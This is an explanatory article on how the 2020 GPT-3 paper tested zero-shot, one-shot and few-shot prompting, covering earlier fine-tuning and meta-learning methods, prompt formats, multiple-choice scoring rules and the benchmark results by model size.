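# Few-shot in-context learning in the 2020 GPT-3 paper: how task performance came to depend on the prompt

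## How language models were taught tasks before 2020

In-context learning means getting a language model to do a task by putting instructions or solved examples in its input, without changing the model itself. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) named the practice in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* and tested it on GPT-3, a large model built by OpenAI. They gave the model the same tasks with no solved example, with one, and with several, and its scores often differed widely between the three cases. Researchers have disagreed ever since over whether GPT-3 learned something from the examples or only used them to identify a task already covered in its training. The result was surprising because, in the years just before, teaching a language model a task had meant changing the model.

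### Predicting the next token

A language model assigns probabilities to text. It handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are short strings of characters. A common word is usually a single token, while a rare word is split into several. GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one taken given the tokens before it:

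p(s₁, …, sₙ) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

A language model needs only one skill, next-token prediction. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To generate text with the model, a program picks a likely token, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. The text that a user supplies for the model to continue is called the prompt.

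These models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer's weights, or parameters, are numbers that determine what output it computes from a given input. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion weights and GPT-3 had 175 billion. Each model also has a context window, the largest number of tokens it can take in at once. The window grew from 512 tokens in the first GPT model to 1,024 in GPT-2 and 2,048 in GPT-3. Text outside the window has no effect on the prediction, so the window limits how many solved examples a prompt can hold.

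A forward pass computes such a network's predictions, while a gradient update changes its weights. In a forward pass, the tokens of the prompt enter the network, each layer computes intermediate numbers (activations) from the layer below, and the top layer gives probabilities for the next token. The activations depend on the prompt, but the weights stay the same. A gradient update starts with a forward pass on text whose next token is already known. A loss function then measures how little probability the network gave to the correct token. The training program uses calculus to compute the gradient, which describes how a small change in each weight would change the loss, and moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Training consists of many of these updates. Someone who uses the finished model runs only forward passes, so if it handles one prompt well and another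 badly, the difference comes from the activations.

### Pre-training and fine-tuning

From 2018 to 2020, researchers usually built a system for a language task in two stages. They first pre-trained a network on a large body of unlabelled text, then fine-tuned it by continuing the gradient updates on labelled examples of that one task.

GPT-1, the first model in OpenAI's series, used this method in 2018. In *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues pre-trained it to predict the next token in more than 7,000 unpublished books. One of their target tasks was textual entailment, in which the model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. They joined the two sentences with a separator token, added a new output layer that turned the network's final activations into probabilities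 for the three labels, and trained the whole model on pairs that people had labelled. Three passes through the labelled data were enough for most tasks. The fine-tuned models set new records on 9 of the 12 datasets, which ranged from about 2,500 to about 550,000 examples.

Later the same year, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, applied the two stages to a network with a different pre-training task. BERT filled in missing words using the text on both sides of the gap, instead of predicting what came next. Fine-tuning again adjusted all the weights, starting from a new copy of the pre-trained network for each task, so a copy tuned for entailment was a different model from a copy tuned to answer questions. Once the network was pre-trained, fine-tuning it for any of the published results took at most an hour on a single specialised processor.

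Under this recipe, a model's ability at a task meant its score on held-out test examples after fine-tuning. This convention was reasonable because a freshly pre-trained BERT had no output layer for entailment and so could not give an entailment label. But the score depended on the dataset and the tuning run as well as the pre-trained weights. On MultiNLI, an entailment benchmark with 392,000 training examples, GPT-1 scored 82.1% and the larger BERT model 86.7%. On RTE, an entailment benchmark with only 2,500 examples, they scored 56.0% and 70.1%. The benchmarks also differ in other ways, so the gap cannot be attributed to size alone. Fine-tuning the larger BERT was sometimes unstable on small datasets, so Devlin and colleagues repeated it with different random starts and kept the run that did best on development data.

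Results from GPT-1 had already suggested that pre-training alone produced some of these abilities. The GPT-1 group tested sentiment classification without fine-tuning by adding the word "very" to a sentence from a film review and checking whether the network gave "positive" or "negative" a higher probability as the next word. OpenAI reported about 80% accuracy with this method, compared with 91.3% for the fine-tuned model on the same benchmark. The measured sentiment ability of one pre-trained network therefore depended on how researchers got an answer from it. Radford and colleagues used such tests to explain why pre-training helped. They suggested that a network may learn many tasks because doing them improves its predictions of text, and noted that accuracy on these tests rose steadily during pre-training. They still reported the fine-tuned scores as their main results.

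Brown and colleagues later gave three reasons for seeking an alternative to fine-tuning. Every new task needed a new labelled dataset, typically of thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples, and such datasets are hard to collect for many useful tasks, such as critiquing a short story. A large network tuned on narrow data can also exploit accidental patterns in that data, in which case its benchmark score overstates how well it can do the task. Finally, people can often learn a new task from a sentence of instruction or a couple of examples.

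### Meta-learning

Meta-learning, or learning to learn, was a separate line of research that worked directly on the shortage of examples. It trains a system to adapt quickly to tasks it has not seen. The training uses many tasks with a few examples each, rather than the many examples of one task used in ordinary training, and treats each whole task as a single training case. An inner loop adapts the system to one task from a small number of examples, conventionally written K. An outer loop runs over many tasks and changes the system so that the inner loop works better next time. Researchers then measure success on tasks that they held back from training.

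The methods differed in what changed during the inner loop. In MAML, short for model-agnostic meta-learning, the weights changed. Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, began with shared starting weights θ. For each task T, the inner loop takes one or a few gradient steps on the K examples:

θ′ = θ − α∇L_T(θ)

Here L_T is the loss on task T and α sets the size of the step. The method then evaluates the adapted weights θ′ on fresh examples of the same task. The outer loop adjusts the starting weights to reduce that second loss, summed over a batch of tasks:

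θ ← θ − β∇ Σ L_T(θ′)

with the gradient taken with respect to θ, the weights before adaptation, and β as the outer step size. The procedure does not look for weights that are good at any one task. It looks for weights from which a few steps of fine-tuning go a long way.

Another approach used recurrent networks, which read their input step by step and carry forward a set of activations, the hidden state, that serves as a memory. In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) trained one on bandit problems, in which a player faces a slot machine with several arms, each with an unknown chance of paying out, and tries to collect as much as possible in a limited number of pulls. After every pull, the network received its last action and the resulting reward. It kept its hidden state between pulls on the same machine and reset it for each new one. The outer loop, an ordinary reinforcement learning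 algorithm, slowly adjusted the weights to raise the total reward per machine. After training, the weights stayed fixed, and the network adapted to each new machine only through changes in its hidden state. The survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the weight updates as slow learning and the changing activations as fast adaptation.

The network did well on bandit problems. With 10 arms and 100 pulls, it collected an average reward of 83.5, compared with 82.8 for an approximation to the Gittins index, a strategy designed for such problems. Random play collected 49.9. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, the network fell behind the Gittins approximation, at 438.9 against 463.7. Duan and colleagues then trained the same kind of network to imitate the Gittins strategy, and it matched the strategy's performance. The shortfall therefore came from the outer training, since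 a network with fixed weights could evidently carry out the better procedure.

Vinyals, Blundell and colleagues (2016), in *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning*, also handled new tasks without changing the network's weights. Their network took a small set of labelled images and an unlabelled one, and returned a label for the unlabelled image, even for kinds of object that were new to it. Finn and colleagues reported that MAML beat the recurrent approach at classifying images from a few examples. MAML could also continue taking gradient steps if more data became available, but adaptation through activations needs only forward passes.

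In the bandit experiments, it is hard to say whether the trained network learns a new task or recognises one. Every machine came from a family that the experimenters had defined, and the network had to work out which member it was facing. The same question is harder to answer for GPT-3 because nobody had defined the family of tasks. Brown and colleagues considered their method closest in structure to RL², with pre-training on text as the outer loop and reading a prompt as the inner one. Researchers soon disagreed about whether this should be called meta-learning.

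### GPT-2 and tasks written as text

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 and a way to test a language model on tasks without fine-tuning. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) began by noting that a system for one task estimates p(output | input), but a system for many tasks should estimate p(output | input, task), because it must also take account of which task it is doing. Language can express the task, the input and the output, so all three can be written as one stretch of text, and the model can produce the output by predicting what comes next.

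Ordinary web pages already contain passages that demonstrate tasks. Researchers at OpenAI trained GPT-2 on about 8 million documents (40 gigabytes), gathered from links that Reddit users had rated well. Some of these documents quoted a French phrase and then gave its English translation. The researchers conjectured that a large enough model would learn to carry out the tasks in such passages, because doing so improves its predictions. To test this, they wrote prompts that imitated how each task might appear in a document.

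| Task | What the prompt contained | GPT-2's score | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA: questions about a passage | The passage, the earlier questions and answers about it, the new question, then "A:" | 55 F1 | 89 F1 for people |
| Summaries of news articles | The article, then "TL;DR:" | 21.4 ROUGE | 21.0 for three sentences picked at random |
| English to French | Example pairs in the form "english sentence = french sentence", then a new English sentence and "=" | 5 BLEU | Slightly better for word-by-word substitution |
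| French to English | Example sentence pairs, then a new sentence | 11.5 BLEU | 33.5 BLEU for the best system trained without paired translations |
| Natural Questions: factual questions | Example questions with answers, then a new question | 4.1% correct | 30 to 50% for systems that search documents |

F1, ROUGE and BLEU measure how much the output overlaps with reference answers that people wrote, on scales up to 100. Most of GPT-2's results were poor by these measures. Its best score was on CoQA, where it equalled or beat three of four baseline systems trained on more than 127,000 question-answer pairs. Even there, Radford and colleagues noticed that GPT-2 often relied on shortcuts, such as answering any "who" question with a name from the passage. In one of their examples, the passage mentions a woman who lives in Sweden, and GPT-2 gave her home as Stockholm. They judged the model's performance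 without fine-tuning "far from use-able" in practice, and OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) called its reading, translation, question answering and summarisation "rudimentary".

Radford and colleagues described all these tests as zero-shot, meaning that they had not altered the model's weights or design. But they included solved examples in the translation and factual-question prompts to help the model infer what kind of answer to give. The CoQA prompts also contained solved examples, as a by-product of the conversation format. One printed prompt, about the 2008 Olympic torch relay, has eight answered questions before the one that GPT-2 had to answer. A year later, Brown and colleagues introduced separate names for tests with no example, one example and several, and by their definitions much of this was few-shot testing. They pointed out that the older term was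 ambiguous, and in their list of contributions they credited Alec Radford with first demonstrating few-shot learning in language models.

The 2019 results don't show how much the example translations helped GPT-2. Radford and colleagues gave the format of the pairs but not their number, and they reported no run without them. For summaries, they did test the prompt's effect, and removing "TL;DR:" from the end of the article lowered the average ROUGE score from 21.4 to 15.0. GPT-2's score on LAMBADA, a test in which the model must supply the last word of a passage, also changed without any change to the weights. It got 52.66% right at first. Many of its errors were words that could continue the sentence but not end it, and a filter that blocked common function words raised the score to 63.24%.

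Fine-tuning remained the measure of what a model could do. Radford and colleagues treated their scores as a baseline, said it was unclear how well GPT-2 could do with fine-tuning, and planned to fine-tune it on the standard benchmarks. By the time of the GPT-3 paper, GPT-2's CoQA result was more than 35 points behind the best system. The reason to continue without fine-tuning was that larger models did better. On Natural Questions, the smallest model in the GPT-2 family, with 117 million weights, scored no higher than 1%, and GPT-2 answered 5.3 times as many questions correctly. Brown and colleagues reasoned that the ability to use a prompt might keep improving with scale, and they tested this by training a model more than a hundred times the size of GPT-2.

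## How the GPT-3 paper put a task into the prompt

### Eight models trained on the same text

Brown and colleagues trained eight models to find out how the use of a prompt changes with model size. The models had 125 million, 350 million, 760 million, 1.3 billion, 2.7 billion, 6.7 billion, 13 billion and 175 billion weights, and the largest was GPT-3. All eight had the same design as GPT-2 except in attention, the operation with which a transformer combines information from different positions in a text. In alternate layers, each position could draw only on nearby positions, which saved computation.

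Every model trained on 300 billion tokens and had a context window of 2,048 tokens. About 60% of the training text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, after a filter removed most pages that did not resemble curated writing. An enlarged version of GPT-2's dataset supplied 22%, two collections of books supplied 16%, and English Wikipedia supplied about 3%. About 93% of the words were English. The models still trained to predict the next token, with no separate stage for translation, question answering or any other tested task.

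Most web documents are shorter than GPT-3's 2,048-token window, so the training program packed several into each window and put a special end-of-text token between them. The network could use that token to treat the text on either side as unrelated. In the tests, only one or two line breaks separated the solved examples in a prompt, so a prompt with many examples resembled a single document that repeats a pattern, such as a phrase list or an answer key.

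Some of the test questions were on the web, which matters for comparing prompts because a model that had memorised an answer might not need examples. Brown and colleagues tried to delete the overlapping passages before training, but a bug left some in, and training GPT-3 again would have cost too much. They scored each benchmark a second time using only the questions with no detected overlap, and most scores barely changed. They marked the results for two benchmarks, PIQA and Winograd, with an asterisk and left out several others whose text was almost entirely in the training data. In the German translation test, the overlapping passages they inspected were in one language, without the matching translation.

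### Zero-shot, one-shot and few-shot

The experiment compared three kinds of prompt. A zero-shot prompt describes the task in ordinary language and presents the new problem, with no solved example. A one-shot prompt adds one solved example, or demonstration. A few-shot prompt typically contains 10 to 100 demonstrations. None of the three settings allows gradient updates.

Brown and colleagues illustrated the settings with a toy translation task and set fine-tuning beside them. The same five lines of text serve for all four methods (the spelling "girafe" on the English side is theirs):

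| Line of text | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translate English to French: | In the prompt | In the prompt | In the prompt | Absent |
| sea otter => loutre de mer | Absent | In the prompt | In the prompt | Used for a gradient update |
| peppermint => menthe poivrée | Absent | Absent | In the prompt | Used for a gradient update |
| plush girafe => girafe peluche | Absent | Absent | In the prompt | Used for a gradient update |
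| cheese => | In the prompt | In the prompt | In the prompt | In the prompt |

The complete one-shot prompt is thus:

```
Translate English to French:
sea otter => loutre de mer
cheese =>
```

A correct continuation of "cheese =>" is "fromage". In fine-tuning, the sea otter pair and the other earlier pairs are no longer in the input when the model receives "cheese =>", and they affect the answer only through the changed weights. In the few-shot setting, the pairs are still in the input. They affect the activations the network computes for "cheese =>", and their influence ends with that prompt. The next test question starts from the same weights, whether it comes from the same benchmark or a different one. So a single set of 175 billion weights produced all of GPT-3's scores, on translation as well as arithmetic, and only the text of the prompt varied.

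Brown and colleagues granted that fine-tuning gave strong results on many benchmarks, but they objected to its reliance on large labelled datasets and wanted to measure a single model that had not been specialised for any task. Lapata, in *Scaling, Prompting and Few-Shot Learning*, a lecture for students at the University of Edinburgh, adds a practical reason: computing a gradient and updating 175 billion weights for every example takes a huge amount of computation. Brown and colleagues left fine-tuning to future work. One NeurIPS reviewer called the lack of fine-tuned results a possible regret, but thought they would have distracted from the main finding. Without them, Brown and colleagues could compare few-shot GPT-3 only with fine-tuned versions of other models, most of them far smaller, and not with a fine-tuned GPT-3.

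The three settings also correspond to different ways of explaining a task to a person. Brown and colleagues separated one-shot from few-shot because people often explain a task with an instruction and one example, as when they hire workers online to label data. Zero-shot testing is the most convenient because it needs no labelled data, but the researchers warned that it is sometimes "unfairly hard". In their example, a person asked to make a table of world records for the 200-metre dash might not know which columns to include, even if they knew every record. But most people would need only the instruction for the toy translation task. Brown and colleagues considered one-shot, and sometimes zero-shot, the fairest comparison with human performance, although few-shot prompts gave the highest scores.

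A zero-shot score may therefore be low because the model cannot do the task or because the instruction does not make clear what counts as an answer. A demonstration can clarify the format without showing how to do the task, so a higher one-shot score is not by itself evidence that the model learned the task from the example.

### Turning benchmarks into text

The benchmarks came as files of questions and answers, so Brown and colleagues had to rewrite each one as text for the model to continue. Their appendix shows a sample for every benchmark, and the lecture notes for Stanford's CS324 course on large language models reproduce several of them. In a few-shot test, K solved items in the same layout come before the unsolved item that the model has to complete.

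| Benchmark | End of the prompt | Desired continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (facts) | "Q: Who played tess on touched by an angel?", then "A:" | Della Reese |
| Arithmetic | "Q: What is 556 plus 497?", then "A:" | 1053 |
| German to English | A German sentence, then "=" | The sentence in English |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | The passage with a blank for its last word, then "->" | The missing word |
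| HellaSwag (everyday events) | A description of a woman and a girl making cake pops, cut off after "They" | "bake them, then frost and decorate" |

Several of these prompts contain no instruction. In the German-to-English prompt, only the solved pairs before the final German sentence and equals sign indicate that the task is translation into English. Other prompts include directions. The prompt for the Winograd Schema Challenge, in which the model must work out what a pronoun refers to, begins with the heading "Final Exam with Answer Key" and a paragraph of directions. The heading makes the prompt resemble a document in which correct answers follow questions.

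Brown and colleagues rewrote each LAMBADA passage as a fill-in-the-blank exercise, and the demonstrations showed that exactly one word should follow the arrow. This prompt replaced the word filter that had raised GPT-2's score on the same test.

These choices complicate the comparison between zero-shot and few-shot scores, because the number of demonstrations was the main difference between the prompts but not always the only one. On some tasks, the researchers included an instruction along with the demonstrations, and on others they included it only when there were no demonstrations. On LAMBADA, the few-shot prompt used a different layout as well as adding solved examples.

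### Drawing the demonstrations and choosing K

Most benchmarks have a training set for fitting a model, a development set for trying out settings, and a test set for the final score. For each test question, Brown and colleagues drew K solved examples at random from the training set to use as demonstrations, wrote them out in the chosen layout, added the unsolved question, and ran the model. Where a benchmark lacked a suitable training set, as with LAMBADA and StoryCloze, they drew from the development set. The original Winograd collection is not divided into these sets, so they drew demonstrations from the same collection as the test questions.

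The program usually drew new demonstrations for each question. On SuperGLUE, a collection of eight language-understanding tasks, K was 32. Six of the tasks used a new set of demonstrations for each problem, while the other two, WSC and MultiRC, used the same set throughout. "Few-shot" therefore refers to the number of solved examples in a single prompt. Over a whole test, the program could use many more labelled examples than K, but nothing carried over from one prompt to the next.

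Drawing new demonstrations for each question also makes a few-shot score an average over many prompts. When Brown and colleagues ran the tests again with different random draws, the score on CoQA went from 85.0 to 86.0 F1, and the score on the harder version of ARC, a set of school science questions, went from 51.5% to 51.6%. These small changes are little evidence of how any individual prompt performs, because if some sets of demonstrations help and others hurt, the effects largely cancel over thousands of questions.

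The context window sets the upper limit on K, because the demonstrations, the new question and the answer must all fit in it together. If an average demonstration takes d tokens, the instruction and new question take q, and the answer takes a, then

K × d + q + a ≤ 2,048

A prompt can hold up to 99 demonstrations if each takes 20 tokens and everything else takes 50, but only 9 if each takes 200 tokens and everything else takes 200. Short items such as OpenBookQA's science questions left room for 100 demonstrations, and the translation tests used 64 sentence pairs. CoQA, whose items each include a passage and a conversation, used 5. One of the paper's conference reviewers named the limited number of demonstrations as a limitation of the method, since tasks such as summarisation take entire articles as input.

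Within that limit, more demonstrations were usually but not always better. Where a benchmark had separate development and test sets, Brown and colleagues tried a few values of K on the development set and ran the best one on the test set. Choosing K this way is standard practice in machine learning, but it uses labelled examples beyond the K in the prompt, and critics objected to it in 2021. The researchers reported test scores when the test set was public. When it was private, the model was often too large to run on the test server, so the researchers reported the development score.

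### Scoring the options in a multiple-choice question

On many of the benchmarks, GPT-3 was used to score supplied answers instead of writing its own. This works because a language model assigns a probability to any continuation of a prompt. For a multiple-choice question, the program put each option in turn after the prompt, read off the probabilities that the model gave to the option's tokens, and took the option with the best score as the model's answer. On HellaSwag, for example, the program tried each of the four endings to the cake story separately after the word "They", rather than listing them all in the prompt.

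Write c for the context, meaning everything before the answer: the instruction if there is one, the K demonstrations with their correct answers, and the new question. If an option consists of n tokens, its total probability, P(option | c), is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Each factor is at most 1, so a longer option tends to have a lower total, whether or not it is correct. For most tasks, Brown and colleagues corrected for this by comparing the likelihood per token. The usual way to compute it is to average the logarithms of the factors:

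score(option) = (1/n) × log P(option | c)

This ranks the options in the same order as the nth root of P(option | c), which is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. In the Stanford CS324 notes, the correction is the probability divided by the number of tokens. Taken literally, that would penalise long options even more, so the division has to apply to the logarithm.

Length is not the only source of bias. Some phrases are common everywhere, and a model may give them a high probability after almost any question. On three benchmarks, ARC, OpenBookQA and RACE (a set of English reading exams), Brown and colleagues used a different score:

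score(option) = P(completion | context) / P(completion | answer context)

The answer context is a generic string, "Answer:" or "A:", with no question before it. The ratio measures how much more probable the option becomes when the model has the actual question and demonstrations. Since the numerator and denominator cover the same tokens, much of the effect of length also cancels. The researchers chose this score for those three benchmarks because it gave better results on the development sets. The Stanford notes say that there is "no principled answer" to how to score a candidate, and call all of these formulas heuristics.

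An example with invented numbers shows how the rules can lead to different answers. Suppose a prompt contains two solved science questions and then asks which gas plants take in to make sugar. The options are "oxygen", which is one token here, and "carbon dioxide", which is two. The model gives "carbon" a probability of 0.25 and gives "dioxide" a probability of 0.96 after "carbon".

| Invented figures | oxygen | carbon dioxide | Option chosen |
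|---|---|---|---|
| Total probability after the full prompt | 0.30 | 0.25 × 0.96 = 0.24 | oxygen |
| Likelihood per token | 0.30 | √0.24 ≈ 0.49 | carbon dioxide |
| Probability after "Answer:" alone | 0.010 | 0.002 | (not used by itself) |
| Ratio of the two probabilities | 0.30 / 0.010 = 30 | 0.24 / 0.002 = 120 | carbon dioxide |

Total probability gives the wrong answer here and both corrections give the right one, but the two corrections can disagree. If "carbon dioxide" had a probability of 0.02 after "Answer:" alone, its ratio would fall to 12. The ratio rule would then choose oxygen, while the per-token rule would still choose carbon dioxide.

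If removing the two solved questions from the prompt lowered the probability of "carbon" from 0.25 to 0.05, and the other figures in the table stayed the same, the total for "carbon dioxide" would be 0.048 and its per-token likelihood about 0.22, less than the 0.30 for oxygen. The program would then record a wrong answer. The benchmark score depends only on which option ranks first, so it can change when demonstrations shift the probabilities modestly, but not when the order stays the same.

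Brown and colleagues handled yes-or-no classification in the same way, after giving the labels meaningful names such as "True" and "False" instead of 1 and 0. For the original Winograd sentences, they kept the ending fixed and varied the text before it. In one example, Grace traded her sweater for a jacket, and she thinks "it" looks dowdy on her. The program replaced the pronoun with "the sweater" in one copy and "the jacket" in another, then checked which copy made the rest of the sentence more probable. The scored words were identical in both copies, so they could not differ in length.

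### Scoring answers that the model writes

Translation and factual questions have too many possible answers to list, so the model had to generate text. The program used beam search with a width of 4: it kept the four most probable partial answers, extended them by a token, kept the best four results, and repeated this until the answers were complete. A length penalty of 0.6 offset the lower total probability of longer answers. The program then scored the output against reference answers using the benchmark's standard measure: BLEU for translation, F1 for some reading tasks, and exact match where only the reference answer counted.

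The format of an answer matters more in free-form tasks than in multiple choice. A model that writes its own answer can give the right name and still fail an exact-match test because it used a full sentence or added an explanation, which cannot happen when the program supplies the options. A few demonstrations with short answers make a short answer more probable. Part of the gain from demonstrations on these tasks may therefore come from the format of the answers, and a benchmark score does not separate this from any improvement in their content.

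## What demonstrations did to GPT-3's benchmark scores

Solved examples in the prompt raised GPT-3's scores on most benchmarks, but the gains varied widely. On WebQuestions, a set of factual questions, accuracy rose from 14.4% with no demonstrations to 41.5% with 64. On the original Winograd sentences, it rose from 88.3% to 88.6%. The table groups a selection of Brown and colleagues' results by the effect of the demonstrations.

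| Effect | Benchmark | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot | Best earlier system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large gain | WebQuestions (facts) | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 | 45.5 |
| Large gain | Natural Questions (facts) | 14.6 | 23.0 | 29.9 | 44.5 |
| Large gain | Romanian to English | 19.9 | 38.6 | 39.5 | 39.9 |
| Large gain | DROP (reasoning with numbers in a passage) | 23.6 | 34.3 | 36.5 | 89.1 |
| Moderate gain | OpenBookQA (science) | 57.6 | 58.8 | 65.4 | 87.2 |
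| Moderate gain | Winogrande (harder pronoun puzzles) | 70.2 | 73.2 | 77.7 | 84.6 |
| Moderate gain | TriviaQA (facts) | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 | 68.0 |
| Little or no gain | Winograd (pronoun puzzles) | 88.3 | 89.7 | 88.6 | 90.1 |
| Little or no gain | ARC Challenge (harder science questions) | 51.4 | 53.2 | 51.5 | 78.5 |
| Little or no gain | HellaSwag (everyday events) | 78.9 | 78.1 | 79.3 | 85.6 |
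| Loss, then gain | LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 | 68.0 |
| Chance level | WiC (word meanings) | 0.0 | 48.6 | 49.4 | 76.1 |

The scores are percentages of correct answers, except for translation (BLEU) and DROP (F1). For WiC, the few-shot score comes from the test set and the other two GPT-3 scores from the development set. Most of the earlier systems were fine-tuned.

The same weights produced all three GPT-3 columns, so an accuracy figure for GPT-3 on WebQuestions is incomplete without the number of demonstrations in the prompt.

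### Where demonstrations helped most

GPT-3 answered the factual questions without access to any documents, so the facts had to come from its weights. The 64 example questions and answers in the prompt would rarely include the answer to the next question. The gain on WebQuestions therefore suggests that the network had stored many answers that it did not produce without examples. Brown and colleagues thought that the questions, or the style of their answers, might be unlike most of GPT-3's training text, and that the model adapted to them when given demonstrations.

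TriviaQA, another set of factual questions, fits that explanation. It accepts many wordings of an answer, so an unexpected wording lowers the score less. For a question about the painter of *Nude Descending a Staircase*, the list of accepted answers has 15 entries, including "duchamp", "R.Mutt" and "Duchampian". GPT-3 scored 64.3% without demonstrations and only 6.9 points more with 64 demonstrations. But the questions in the two sets also differ, and Brown and colleagues did not measure how much of either gain came from the wording of answers.

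In translation from Romanian to English, nearly all of the gain came with the first example. One Romanian sentence and its English translation raised the score from 19.9 to 38.6 BLEU, and 63 more pairs added 0.9. GPT-3 could not have learned the vocabulary of a language from a single pair, so it must have learned Romanian from its training text. Part of the gain may come from a change in the prompt's format, since the zero-shot prompt asked for a translation in question-and-answer form, while the other prompts put an equals sign between the two sentences.

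GPT-3's average score across the six translation directions that Brown and colleagues tested rose from 22.0 BLEU with no example translations to 29.6 with one and 33.8 with 64. Between zero and 64 examples, the average gain was about 17 points for translation into English and 6.5 for translation out of it. English to Romanian reached only 21.0, against 38.5 for the best fine-tuned system. Brown and colleagues suspected that the cause was the tokenizer, which OpenAI had developed for GPT-2's almost entirely English training text. Few-shot GPT-3 beat the best supervised results they could find for French to English and German to English, but they doubted that those results were the real state of the art.

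### Where demonstrations made little difference

On the 273 Winograd sentences, the three scores correspond to 241, 245 and 242 correct answers, differences too small to count as an effect. GPT-3 had little room to improve, since the best fine-tuned system scored 90.1%. GPT-3's training data contained 132 of the sentences in a different format, but its score was only 2.6% lower on the items with no detected overlap.

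Demonstrations do not always help, even when a model has a lot of room to improve. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, GPT-3 got about half right both with no demonstrations and with 50, while the best fine-tuned system got 78.5%. On the high-school part of RACE, a set of English reading exams, GPT-3's score rose only from 45.5% to 46.8% with demonstrations, while the best system got 90.0%.

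The type of task doesn't predict the effect either. OpenBookQA consists of multiple-choice science questions, like ARC Challenge, and GPT-3 gained 7.8 points on it. GPT-3 also gained 7.5 points on Winogrande, which uses the same kind of pronoun puzzle and the same scoring method as Winograd. Winograd had 7 demonstrations and Winogrande had 50, but ARC Challenge also had 50.

For some reading tests, the zero-shot prompt already contained answered questions. In the sample items for CoQA and RACE, three answered questions about the passage come before the one GPT-3 has to answer. These examples show the expected format, which may be why demonstrations based on other passages added only 3.5 points on CoQA and even less on RACE.

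### Comparing two sentences

In WiC, a model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, such as "outfitter" in one sentence about a safari and another about buying boots. With 32 demonstrations, GPT-3 scored 49.4% on the test set, where guessing would give about 50%. Brown and colleagues tried several phrasings of the task, but none worked well. Other researchers tried new prompts for it in 2021.

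The zero-shot score on WiC was 0.0% for all eight models. A model that gave the same answer every time would get about half of these yes-or-no questions right, so a score of zero suggests a problem with the prompt or the scoring. Brown and colleagues did not explain the zero scores. The rise to 48.6% with one example probably reflects a change from unusable answers to guessing.

GPT-3 was also weak on ANLI, a set of entailment questions that its creators selected for being hard for language models. With three possible labels, guessing gives about 33%. On the third and final round of questions, GPT-3 scored 34.5% zero-shot, 35.1% one-shot and 40.2% few-shot, and the smaller models stayed close to chance. Brown and colleagues suggested that part of the cause might be that GPT-3 processes text from left to right. A network that processes text in both directions, as BERT does, may be better at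 looking back and comparing two passages. They did not train such a network, so they did not test this.

### How the LAMBADA prompt worked

LAMBADA is the clearest case in which demonstrations showed the model what kind of answer to give. In the zero-shot test, GPT-3 received each passage as ordinary text, and nothing indicated that the next word had to end the sentence. The same problem had already lowered GPT-2's score. For example, "new" is a sensible continuation of "a ball, a glove, and a", but the test counts it as wrong because it can't be the last word.

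The one-shot and few-shot tests used the fill-in-the-blank layout. Slightly shortened, Brown and colleagues' illustration of it is:

```
Alice and Bob were friends. Alice went to visit her friend ____. -> Bob
George bought a ball, a glove, and a ____. ->
```

The full stop after the blank shows that the missing word ends the sentence, and the single word after the first arrow shows that the answer is one word long, so "bat" fits and "new" no longer does. With 15 demonstrations in this layout, GPT-3's accuracy rose from 76.2% to 86.4%.

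With demonstrations, GPT-3 also gave the right word a higher probability. Perplexity is the reciprocal of the geometric mean probability that a model gives to the correct text. GPT-3's perplexity fell from 3.00 to 1.92, so that mean rose from about 33% to 52%.

With one demonstration, GPT-3's accuracy dropped to 72.5%, and the seven smaller models also did worse than with none. Brown and colleagues suggested that the models needed several examples to recognise the pattern. Completing a plain passage takes the kind of prediction GPT-3 made throughout its training, but almost anything could follow an arrow. One example may not be enough to show that the missing word belongs there.

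Brown and colleagues reported no test of the new layout without demonstrations, so the comparison with the zero-shot score mixes the effect of the layout with that of the examples. The one-shot and few-shot prompts share a layout, so comparing them better isolates the effect of adding examples. With 14 more examples, GPT-3's accuracy rose by 13.9 points.

Whether the new prompt helped at all depended on the size of the model:

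| Weights | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot | Few-shot minus zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 42.7 | 22.0 | 22.0 | −20.7 |
| 350 million | 54.3 | 47.1 | 40.4 | −13.9 |
| 760 million | 60.4 | 52.6 | 63.2 | +2.8 |
| 1.3 billion | 63.6 | 58.3 | 57.0 | −6.6 |
| 2.7 billion | 67.1 | 61.1 | 78.1 | +11.0 |
| 6.7 billion | 70.3 | 65.4 | 79.1 | +8.8 |
| 13 billion | 72.5 | 69.0 | 81.3 | +8.8 |
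| 175 billion | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 | +10.2 |

Brown and colleagues put the smallest model's drop in accuracy at "almost 20%", and their appendix gives 20.7 points. The figure is uncertain because the model's few-shot entries in the appendix may simply repeat its one-shot results. The two tests have the same accuracy and perplexity, and their scores also match on Winograd, PIQA, StoryCloze and many other benchmarks.

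The 350-million-weight model is better evidence that the prompt could hurt performance, since its accuracy fell with one example and again with 15. Accuracy probably fell because the new layout took away the ordinary story text that small models could continue fairly well, and they could not work out from the examples what to do instead. Models with 2.7 billion weights or more could use the pattern. With 15 examples, the smallest of these scored 10 points above the previous record, set by a model with 17 billion weights.

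### Larger models gained more from examples

Brown and colleagues also plotted average accuracy on 42 benchmarks against model size. Few-shot accuracy rose faster than zero-shot accuracy as the models grew, and they took this as a sign that larger models are better at in-context learning. They described the average as heuristic and said it was not a rigorous or meaningful benchmark in itself.

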